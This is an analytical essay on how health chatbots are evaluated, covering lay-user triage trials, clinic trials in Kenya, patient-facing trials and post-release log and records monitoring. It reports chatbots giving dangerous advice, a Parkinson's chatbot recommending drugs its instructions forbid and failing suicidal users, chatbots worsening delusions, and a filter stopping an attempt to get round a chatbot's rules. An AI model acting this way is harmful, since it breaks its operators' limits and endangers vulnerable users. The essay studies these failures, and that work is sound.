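Dispositions don't have this problem, because everyone had to choose exactly one. They also matter more for safety. The models alone averaged 56.3% on dispositions, and participants across all four groups averaged 43.0%. Chatbot users did not differ significantly from the control group. With 600 responses per group, the study could have missed a true difference of about five percentage points, so the chatbots may have helped or harmed slightly. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

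### Where the right answers got lost

The chatbots nearly always found a relevant condition when they had the whole case, but in the conversation logs they mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time. The rate fell by roughly 25 points because the model didn't get the necessary facts or misread them. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers about 35 points less often than the chatbots had mentioned one. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers explain that participants did not always notice the diagnosis or remember it when they wrote their answer.

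Participants were also poor at choosing among suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

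To see how the losses happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant given the gallstones case who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion.

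The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Two others focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One gave a participant in the UK both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Users sometimes made things worse by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. But some noticed a chatbot's mistake and steered the conversation away from it.

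Two GPT-4o users were given the subarachnoid haemorrhage case, and both reported a very bad headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. GPT-4o told the first to rest in a dark room and consider a painkiller, and the second to go to an emergency department. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency because the messages were so similar, but the wording in The Star suggests that GPT-4o had a reason to treat the two differently. Only the second user wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and sudden onset is the classic sign of this kind of bleeding. Telling the first user to rest was still dangerous, because those symptoms can also mean meningitis and GPT-4o did not ask how the headache had started.

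Doctors are trained to ask such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper argues that most tests of chatbots start too late, from a case that somebody has already organized.

### Whether cheaper tests could have predicted the result

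Bean and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores would have predicted these failures. They took 236 questions about the conditions in their ten cases from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations, and compared each model's score on a condition with the results of the people who had used that model for the matching case. In several instances, the model scored above 80% while its users' accuracy was below 20%.

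The scores were largely uncorrelated with human results. If the two had risen and fallen together, the scores could still have been useful despite the difference in level. Some scores were also very imprecise. Only six questions concerned tinnitus, for example, so a single answer changed that score by 17 points.

The team then used GPT-4o to simulate participants. It read each case, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions as the human participants, ten times for each pairing of case and chatbot. It chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, better than people on both. Its results also varied much less than theirs. In 26 of the 30 pairings, the ten runs were either all right or all wrong about the disposition.

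To measure how well the simulation predicted human results, the team fitted a straight line across the ten cases for each chatbot:

human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

The regression coefficient, b, is the slope of the line. For dispositions it was 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that if the simulated participants do 30 points better on one case than on another, we should expect real people to do about 10 points better. If the slope were 0, the simulated results would not help predict the human ones. These estimates are rough because there were only ten cases. The interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.58, and the one for Command R+ includes 0.

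A slope can also be low because the simulated participants respond too uniformly. Suppose people get easy cases right 60% of the time and hard cases right 25% of the time, while simulated participants always get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. The simulation separates easy cases from hard ones perfectly, but the slope is only (60 − 25) ÷ (100 − 0) = 0.35. The results for dispositions are therefore compatible with a simulation that identifies the harder cases fairly well but gets the error rates badly wrong. This explanation doesn't work for naming conditions, where the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

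The simulator used a short prompt and no persona, so newer simulators that imitate users holding back facts or resisting advice may better predict what people do.

Both of these checks also compare cases rather than models. A hospital or regulator choosing between chatbots needs to know whether the one with the higher score will also serve its users better, and three models are too few to answer that. Bean and colleagues have shown that a high score doesn't guarantee good results with people, but a higher score may still make a difference.

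### Participants who were not ill

Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford University, told the reporters that people may use a chatbot differently when the problem is their own. Reiter makes the same objection to role-play. Random assignment partly answers it, because participants in the control group were not ill either, so any lack of effort or worry should have lowered accuracy in every group. The objection is therefore a better reason to doubt the 34.5% figure than to doubt that chatbot users did no better than people with a search engine.

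Role-play may still put chatbots at a particular disadvantage. A person with gallstones can say from experience whether the pain gets worse after meals, but a participant playing that patient can answer only if the written case mentions it. A chatbot's good questions are therefore less useful in such a study than they would be with a real patient.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied 13,917 US users of the Fitbit app who discussed their own symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot that Google had built on its Gemini model. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user first. For participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's first five suggestions. The four interviewing versions included it in about 72% to 78% of cases, and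 each significantly outperformed the user-led version.

These figures describe the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it, so the closest Oxford figure is the 66% to 73%. Even that comparison is loose because the cases and scoring differ. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some already had it when they started the conversation, which may have affected how they described their symptoms. Still, the comparison between versions is randomized, so it is good evidence that interviewing reduces the first of the two losses. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to what users left out. The Oxford logs don't support that, because more of the right answers were lost after the chatbot had given them than before.

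People also seem to like chatbots that ask for context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two chatbots and preferred the one that asked for more. But the study measured their opinions, and people can like a chatbot without it changing their decisions.

### When people only have to read the answer

A German experiment tested how people use medical advice, separately from how well they describe their symptoms. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people to choose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care for a case that a real patient had written. The researchers entered the case into either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, so participants could not leave out any information. Participants then saw the result and chose again.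 Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada, but went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT.

Participants' overall accuracy did not change after they read ChatGPT's answer, but the results differed by type of case. They recognised more of the emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%), though there were too few emergencies to rule out chance. They recognised fewer of the cases that needed only self-care (8.1%, down from 16.3%). Evaluators who report only overall accuracy would miss that ChatGPT had made people more cautious.

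Chatbots of that period also gave advice of limited accuracy. A 2025 review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found average accuracies of 58% to 70% for language models choosing a disposition and 47% to 62% for laypeople. Even someone who followed such a model's advice exactly would have gained only modestly.

Users with medical training can gain far more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to a group with a language model or a control group. Students with the model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% in the control group. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The students probably knew which findings to enter and how to judge the reply. The cases were also too hard for most of them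 to solve alone, while the Oxford cases were common illnesses that people could look up. The Oxford result may therefore not extend to rare diseases, as Bean and colleagues acknowledge.

### Trials with newer models and interfaces

All three Oxford models are now old. OpenAI told the reporters that its current models are much better at health questions than GPT-4o and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Both changes should help, but the sixfold figure comes from the company's own data and is a comparison with a chatbot that may have asked very few questions. In CARE-Bench, newer models still often recommended care before they had the facts they needed.

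Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a much larger trial that used more recent models. According to its registration, it enrolled 6,360 people and used 48 cases. Participants made a first guess, consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine, and answered again. The researchers also tested models alone and 33 physicians on the same cases. The results are much easier to generalise with 48 cases than with ten. However, the trial excluded people who finished in under six minutes with the chatbot or three with the search engine, as well as those who answered "don't know". Real users who skim an answer are among the most likely to miss a warning, so these exclusions could make the chatbot look more helpful than it is.

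*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a smaller trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences that began in July 2026, tests a way to reduce both losses. It compares ordinary GPT-4o with a version that first asks about the patient's history, then lists the possible conditions, their likelihood and a recommended disposition in a fixed format. Because the new version changes both the questions and the format, a better result would not show which change had helped. It would also be weak evidence about newer models.

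### How to find out whether better models help people

A decisive experiment would have to vary the model and the way people use it separately. Evaluators could assign participants at random to one of five conditions:

- an older model, such as Llama 3, which anyone can still run because Meta published it
- a current model in its ordinary form
- the same current model, with instructions to interview the user before answering
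- the current model's answer to the complete case, which participants read without chatting
- participants' usual sources, without a chatbot

If people did better with the current model than with the old one, better models would be helping. If people who only read the chatbot's answer did better still, the main remaining problem would be getting the facts to the chatbot. If those readers still chose the wrong level of care when the answer was right, the answer would need to be presented better. A group that searches the web without AI is harder to set up than it was in 2024 because search engines now show AI answers, which the Lahore trial disables.

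Each case should come with extra facts that participants can consult when the chatbot asks a question. Evaluators should judge success by what people decide rather than by the gap between the model's performance and its users', which would also shrink if the model got worse. If responses were independent, about 390 per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct dispositions from 43% to 53%, while a five-point rise would require about 1,550 per group. Evaluators would also need many more than ten cases.

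To find out whether benchmark scores predict how well people do with a chatbot, evaluators would have to repeat the experiment with perhaps a dozen chatbots whose scores differ widely.

A final stage would need people who are actually ill. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) shows that random assignment is feasible across thousands of outpatient visits. In its month-long experiment in 2025, patients had access to a chatbot in 5,838 visits and no access in 5,828 others with the same group of physicians. Researchers could ask such patients, after the chat but before the doctor sees them, what they would have done if the chatbot had been their only source of advice.

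## Do better answers lead to better health?

Asking patients what they would do does not measure what happens to their health. Health researchers distinguish process measures, which describe the care itself, from outcome measures, which describe what happened to the patient. An under-triage rate is a process measure, while the number of people who die of a missed heart attack is an outcome measure.

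Fewer errors do not necessarily lead to better health. A chatbot that recommends antibiotics for a cold has made an error, but the cold will go away within a week or so either way. People also ignore good advice. Because serious harm is rare, a real reduction in it can go undetected among a few thousand patients.

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, show that changes in error rates can differ greatly from changes in patients' health. Penda's tool, AI Consult, advises clinicians and is never seen by patients, so its results don't show what happens when someone follows a chatbot's advice at home.

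### Fewer errors in Penda's clinics

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. While the officer fills in the electronic record, GPT-4o checks each section in the background. A green tick means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red pop-up, for example about an unnecessary antibiotic, stays until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision.

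*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Without knowing which clinicians had the tool, 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. After an introductory month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

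These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together, the two sets of figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only a little better than chance about whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). Because they didn't know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to have hidden a difference than created one. The physicians also saw only the notes, which is a bigger problem. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who listened to a child's chest but didn't record it could look careless,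 so part of the improvement may come from fuller notes rather than better care. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and about 39% answered. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the group with the tool and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians had found a treatment error in about half of all visits, but only about one in 25 of the patients who answered had not improved, so most people evidently got better despite the error.

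Outcome measures can mislead too. An evaluator who took staying with Penda as a sign of good care would have rewarded inappropriate prescribing, because patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that the patients given inappropriate medicines felt they had got what they needed.

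### A trial of treatment failure

The larger test of patients' health was a trial published in 2026 by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. This is a cluster-randomised trial, because all the patients of one clinician are in the same group. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant any of these within 14 days:

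- the patient returned to primary care with unresolved symptoms
- the patient needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care
- there was a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis, a delayed referral, an inappropriate prescription, a life-threatening event or death

Research assistants phoned on days 3 and 14 without knowing the patient's group, and two family physicians reviewed each reported event. An inappropriate prescription could count as a failure even if the patient recovered, so the definition of failure is not purely an outcome measure.

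Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, however, the researchers estimate an odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool. The direction probably reversed because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but only 9% of those in the group without it. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but this is the adjusted estimate, and the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

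### What the result rules out

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.55 to 1.08. When an event occurs in only 2% of cases, the odds ratio is almost the same as the risk ratio, so the interval ranges from about 45% fewer failures to 8% more. The tool is therefore unlikely to have caused many extra failures. Agweyu and colleagues put the absolute difference at between 13 fewer and 1 more failures per 1,000 patients.

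The limit on benefit is much looser. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and they conclude that a large benefit is unlikely. The range for the odds ratio only just excludes a halving, but the range for the absolute difference includes 13 fewer failures per 1,000, which would be more than half of them. The two ranges come from different statistical models, so a halving is at the edge of what the data allow, while a reduction of 10% or 20% is well within it.

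The earlier study also gives reason to expect a small effect. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, errors cause half of these failures, and the tool prevents 13% of the errors. It would then prevent 20 × 0.5 × 0.13 = 1.3 failures per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the finding of fewer errors, but it gives no firm evidence that fewer errors made patients healthier.

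Fourteen days is also too short to see some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, was about to treat a four-month-old boy for a cold when a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had missed it, the boy might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and a trial like this one would not have counted his case as a failure.

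### Serious harm in the Penda trial

There were 33 serious adverse events in the trial (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. The interval for the odds ratio comparing the two groups runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues write in their summary that the tool "was safe", but this wide interval better supports their later warning that the trial doesn't establish equal safety.

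Reviewing events one by one also misses some harm. A reviewer can recognise bad advice that a clinician followed, but will struggle to recognise a death that occurred because the clinician saw a green tick and didn't think further. Comparing death rates between the two groups would detect both kinds of harm, given enough patients.

Six family physicians also judged 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 918 as mostly or definitely safe. Yet a lot of sound advice evidently had little effect. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the physicians considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 cases.

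The physicians did rate the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. But the researchers found no difference in the use of antibiotics for fever, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. As in the earlier study, the notes may have improved more than the care.

The software explains little of the contrast between the studies. Both used the second version of AI Consult, running on GPT-4o. In their report of the trial, Agweyu and colleagues specify a May 2025 release of the model, but they call the earlier tool "almost identical". The support for clinicians differed more. In the first study, Penda coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against colleagues, and the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Before the coaching began, treatment errors had been only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could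 have been due to chance. The trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool.

The trial also began four days after the first study ended, at mostly the same clinics. Some of its control clinicians had probably used the tool that spring and learned from it, which would make the two groups more alike.

### Randomised trials with patients

Researchers have also randomly assigned patients to chatbots. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, which interviews hospital outpatients in western China through a phone app and writes a report for the specialist. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) tested Kai, a mental health chatbot, with distressed university students in Israel. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan,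 Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment.

| Trial | Participants | What the researchers measured | When | Was harm counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 2,069 analysed | Length of the consultation, and ratings by patients and specialists | Around the visit | No |
| Shoshani | 995 randomised | Self-reported anxiety, depression, trauma symptoms and well-being | After 12 weeks, and three months later | Yes, with no serious adverse effects reported |
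| Tan and colleagues | 5,960 randomised, 802 analysed | How prepared people felt, and clinicians' ratings of the conversations | Straight after the chat, with a small survey at 14 days | Only as safety ratings of the text |

PreA shortened the average consultation from 4.4 to 3.1 minutes. Specialists also found its reports far more useful than those for the control group, but the control reports gave only the patient's age and sex. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that the trial did not measure diagnostic accuracy against a reference standard, repeat visits or adverse events. He adds that some of the work moved to the patients, who spent about 3.5 minutes with PreA to save the doctor 1.3 minutes. The trial would have counted a shorter consultation as a success even if the specialist had saved the time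 by skipping an examination that would have found a lump, rather than by not repeating PreA's questions.

In the Google study, both groups used a chatbot built on the same model, but the control version had fewer instructions. The comparison can show which chatbot is better, but not whether either is better than using no chatbot. Immediately after the chat, 74% of those who used the full version felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% of the control group. Only 95 people answered the 14-day survey, and 59 of them had seen a clinician by then.

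Clinicians rated every step of the conversation as safe in 94% of the sampled chats with the full version and 96% of those with the control version, which is not a significant difference. They did not rate at least one step as safe in about 12 of the 189 chats with the full version, but nobody checked whether those people came to harm. Tan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the patients' own, so patients' feeling that a chatbot helped them is a poor substitute for a safety check.

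The Kai trial comes closest to measuring health because it tracked symptoms, which are the outcome in mental health care. ConsultantLive reports that after 12 weeks, anxiety scores had fallen about two points more with Kai than with group therapy or a waiting list. Among students who began with clinical anxiety, 58% of those using Kai no longer had it, compared with 14% after group therapy and 10% on the waiting list.

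The results warrant caution. Participants reported their own symptoms and knew which treatment they were getting. Many had stopped responding by the three-month follow-up (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*). Group therapy did no better than the waiting list at reducing anxiety, so beating it is less impressive than it sounds. Shoshani is also the chief psychologist of the company that makes Kai.

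*Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) reports no serious adverse effects. But with 336 students assigned to Kai, the true rate could still be almost 1% by the rule of three. It could be higher if the students who got worse were the ones who stopped replying. Kai's users also became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy in future. That may be harmless for someone who has recovered, but it could delay care for someone who relapses.

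*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes another mental health trial, which lasted six weeks, included 540 adults and listed adverse events among its outcomes. It compared a therapy app with a digital workbook, a tougher comparison than a waiting list. Results can also be less favorable over longer follow-up. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year.

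### A trial that could detect benefit or damage

A clinic network or insurer could test whether a patient-facing chatbot changes people's health by offering it to a random half of its patients and leaving the others with their usual sources of health information. The analysis should keep all patients in the group they were assigned to, even those who never open the chatbot, because people who choose to use it may be healthier or more worried than those who don't. Many in the control group will use ChatGPT anyway, so the trial would measure the effect of offering this chatbot, not the effect of chatbots in general.

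Researchers should take the main outcomes from medical records, since too many people stop answering surveys. Hospital admissions alone would be a poor measure, because a chatbot that correctly sends people with heart attacks to hospital will increase admissions while saving lives. Deaths, lasting disability and cancers found at a late stage are better measures of harm, although late diagnoses would take a year or more to appear. To assess benefit, the trial could measure how long people were ill or how well they controlled a condition such as high blood pressure. It should also count unnecessary visits.

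The researchers would need to decide in advance how much extra harm they could accept, for example one additional serious event per 1,000 people. The chatbot would have improved health on that measure if the whole confidence interval showed fewer events with it, and damaged health if the whole interval showed more. If the interval included zero but stayed below the limit, any extra harm would be acceptably small. If it included both zero and the limit, the question would remain open. The Penda trial would leave the question open, because its data on deaths and hospital admissions are compatible with about three extra events per 1,000 patients.

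A study of people at high risk, such as those who have just left hospital with heart failure, would record more events and give a clearer answer with fewer participants. But that answer might not apply to the much larger number of people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a cough.

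## Can monitoring after release find the harms?

A trial of that kind takes a year or more, and hundreds of millions of people already ask chatbots about rashes, coughs and more serious symptoms. Monitoring after release means looking for harm in this ordinary use. Investigators can read conversation logs, search health records, or collect individual cases from the press, medical journals and the courts. Logs rarely show what the user did next, and health records rarely include what the chatbot wrote.

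### The first 2,035 conversations of a Parkinson's chatbot

jAImes is a free chatbot that answers the German public's questions about Parkinson's disease. Parkinson Stiftung, a non-profit foundation, runs it. The chatbot draws its answers from a library of 221 documents, and its instructions forbid it to interpret a diagnosis, advise on doses or recommend a change of treatment. If a user mentions suicide, it should reply supportively and direct them to emergency services at once. Unlike in the AMIE study, no clinician watches the conversations.

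Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, examined all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of public use, between November 2025 and March 2026. Most were short, with a median of two exchanges. The team's method, CARE-LLM, has four steps:

1. A language model that is not part of the chatbot screens every conversation. It rates each one good, partially adequate or inadequate, and flags some for human review.
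2. Clinicians review the flagged conversations, along with any that users rated badly, and decide which contain a critical event, meaning a dangerous error or omission.
3. Clinicians also read a random sample of the conversations that the model rated good, to see what it missed.
4. The team groups the critical events by type of failure and repairs each type differently, for example by adding documents to the library or rewriting the crisis instructions.

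The screening model rated 1,803 conversations (88.6%) good, 224 partially adequate and 8 inadequate. Lange read the 212 conversations it flagged and 12 more that users had rated badly, then passed 45 of them to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical events. The neurologists also read 100 of the conversations rated good and found four more critical events. Without that check, the team would have reported about one critical event per 400 conversations.

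| Type of failure | Among flagged conversations | In the sample of 100 rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary: the chatbot answers confidently although its library doesn't cover the question | 1: false information about a clinical trial and its lead researcher | 4: an inappropriate drug for dementia, a drug for tremor that is not a first choice, a wrong duration for a slow-release drug, and one drug mistaken for another |
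| Robustness: manipulative or misleading prompts throw the chatbot off course | 1: a safety filter interrupted an exchange that looked like an attempt to get round the rules | None |
| Escalation: the chatbot doesn't follow its emergency instructions | 3: inadequate replies to users with suicidal thoughts | None |

### How many critical events the screening missed

Four in 100 is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Applying these rates to all the conversations rated good gives:

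- best estimate: 1,803 × 0.04 ≈ 72 critical events
- lower end: 1,803 × 0.016 ≈ 29
- upper end: 1,803 × 0.098 ≈ 177

Even the lower figure is nearly six times the five events that the team found by reviewing flagged conversations.

The 100 conversations were a random sample, as the calculation assumes. It also assumes that the neurologists judged them correctly, which is less certain. Each neurologist read a different half of the sample, and they discussed a conversation only if one of them had marked it as borderline, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed. The interval also treats the conversations as independent, but jAImes is anonymous, so one user could account for several of them.

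Lange and colleagues do not estimate the total number of critical events, and they warn against adding the five to the four. Adding the five to the 72 would not give a reliable total either. The model flagged and rated conversations separately, so it could flag one it had rated good. It rated 232 conversations below good, but the team reviewed only 224 conversations in all, so at least eight of the lower-rated ones went unread.

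The screening model also missed drug errors. All four events in the sample concerned drugs, while none of the five among the flagged conversations did. A language model can easily recognise that a user is talking about suicide, but it needs medical knowledge to notice that memantine is a poor choice for dementia in Parkinson's disease. Lange and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the sample revealed no new type of failure. That result depends on a very broad category, which groups a wrong drug with a mistake about where a researcher works. Two of the four errors were drug recommendations, which the chatbot's instructions seem to forbid.

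Some critical events are more dangerous than others. The mistake about the researcher is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a patient who confuses two of his drugs could take the wrong one. The figure of 72 is therefore not a count of injuries, and nobody knows whether any user was harmed.

A larger sample would have given a more precise estimate. If the neurologists had read four times as many conversations, 400, and found 16 critical events, the interval would have been about half as wide, running from about 2.5% to 6.4%, or roughly 45 to 115 events. Precision depends mainly on how many conversations clinicians read, not on how many the chatbot has held, so reading 400 would be a modest effort for a company with many more users.

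### A missed crisis and a late discovery

Three jAImes users explicitly mentioned suicidal thoughts. Two received emergency contacts, though the neurologists thought the replies fell short of the intended response. The third, who had recently been diagnosed with Parkinson's, received no crisis contacts or other direct support.

The screening flagged this conversation, but the team ran it only once, after the 129 days were over and possibly months after the user wrote. Nobody could have contacted the user anyway, because the service collects no names or addresses. The team reconsidered this policy after discovering the failure but kept it, arguing that people disclose stigmatised problems more readily when they are anonymous. That argument is reasonable, but anonymity makes immediate screening more important. An automatic check that flagged the message within seconds could have displayed a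 crisis line without identifying the user.

The team rewrote the crisis instructions in March 2026 and repeated the conversation, and this time the chatbot responded as intended. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this confirms the repair of only one failure, and that jAImes went public without a formal safety test. Clinicians had tried it informally for about six months and found none of these failures. Simulated patients with suicidal thoughts might well have exposed the weak crisis response before a real person encountered it. A simulation would have been less likely to reveal every drug error, because its designers would have had to think of the right questions.

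The people who run jAImes also led the study. The founder of the company that built jAImes is joint first author, and the foundation's president is a co-author. Neither man judged any conversations. The two neurologists who judged them have no ties to the company or the foundation, but they work in the same hospital department as the president. The team published a result that reflects poorly on its screening, which counts in its favour. But outsiders can't check the judgements, because the logs contain personal details that the team can't fully remove.

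### What OpenAI publishes from its logs

Clinicians could read only a tiny fraction of the conversations people have with ChatGPT, and only OpenAI decides which figures about them to release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These estimates of how many users are in distress don't show how many ChatGPT helped or harmed.

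OpenAI reports only relative changes in the chatbot's behaviour in live conversations. It estimates that, after an update to GPT-5, replies that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations and in those about suicide or self-harm, and about 80% less common in conversations with users who seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot. It does not say how common such replies were before or after the update, so the 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

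OpenAI publishes absolute failure rates for its internal tests, but not for real conversations. In the tests, the updated model met the company's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations and 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to provoke failures, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

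The estimates of distress are also uncertain because false alarms are a problem for any detector of rare events, as OpenAI acknowledges. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, these errors could make up most of the 0.07% estimate unless the company corrects for them. OpenAI does not publish the detector's error rates. Clinicians who rated the model's replies also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

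These figures cover only mental health and emotional dependence. OpenAI could take a random sample of conversations about physical health, have independent clinicians read them, and publish how many contained a critical event. The much smaller jAImes team did almost the same thing, and its result was more informative than a percentage reduction.

### Thirty-eight patients in Danish health records

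Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, of Aarhus University, looked for harm in psychiatric records instead. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes how they searched more than ten million clinical notes from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings generated by ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

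The notes described 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. Delusions had worsened in 11 of them. In six, the chatbot appeared to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about methods of self-harm. Five had used chatbots to obsess over calories, which aggravated an eating disorder. The notes also described apparent benefits. Chatbots had helped 32 patients understand symptoms, cope with loneliness or get informal talk therapy, and another 20 had used one for practical tasks.

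The rate depends on what the 38 is divided by. Reiter describes the study as covering 1.5 million people, but that is roughly the region's population. Aarhus University's *New research* and Petrova both say the researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients.

| Compared with | Share | What the share describes |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.4 million residents | 0.003% | Very little, since most residents were never patients of the service |
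| Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 0.07% | Patients whose notes mention a possible harm from a chatbot |
| 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot | 30% | Possible harm among the users whom staff happened to write about |

These figures can't be used to calculate the risk to a psychiatric patient who uses a chatbot, because the researchers don't know how many of the 54,000 patients used one. Staff did not routinely ask. Surveys suggest that most users' notes don't mention chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, though some of those surveys included only people who already used chatbots, and KFF's figure for US adults was 16%. But even if only 5% of the Danish patients had used one, that would be 2,700 people, and the notes mention chatbots for only 126.

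The 30% is probably too high, because a psychiatrist is more likely to record that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it helped with an everyday task. The 0.07% may well be too low, and Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". However, it is not a strict minimum for harm caused by chatbots, because the chatbot may have done no damage in some of the 38 cases.

Notes are poor evidence that a chatbot caused harm. Someone whose delusions are worsening may talk to a chatbot more because of them, and might have become just as ill without it. Possible harms appeared in the notes increasingly often during the study, but Aarhus University points out that staff were also becoming more aware of chatbots. The notes also seldom include what the chatbot wrote. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review, observes that in some reported cases, patients mention using a chatbot but not what they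 have told it.

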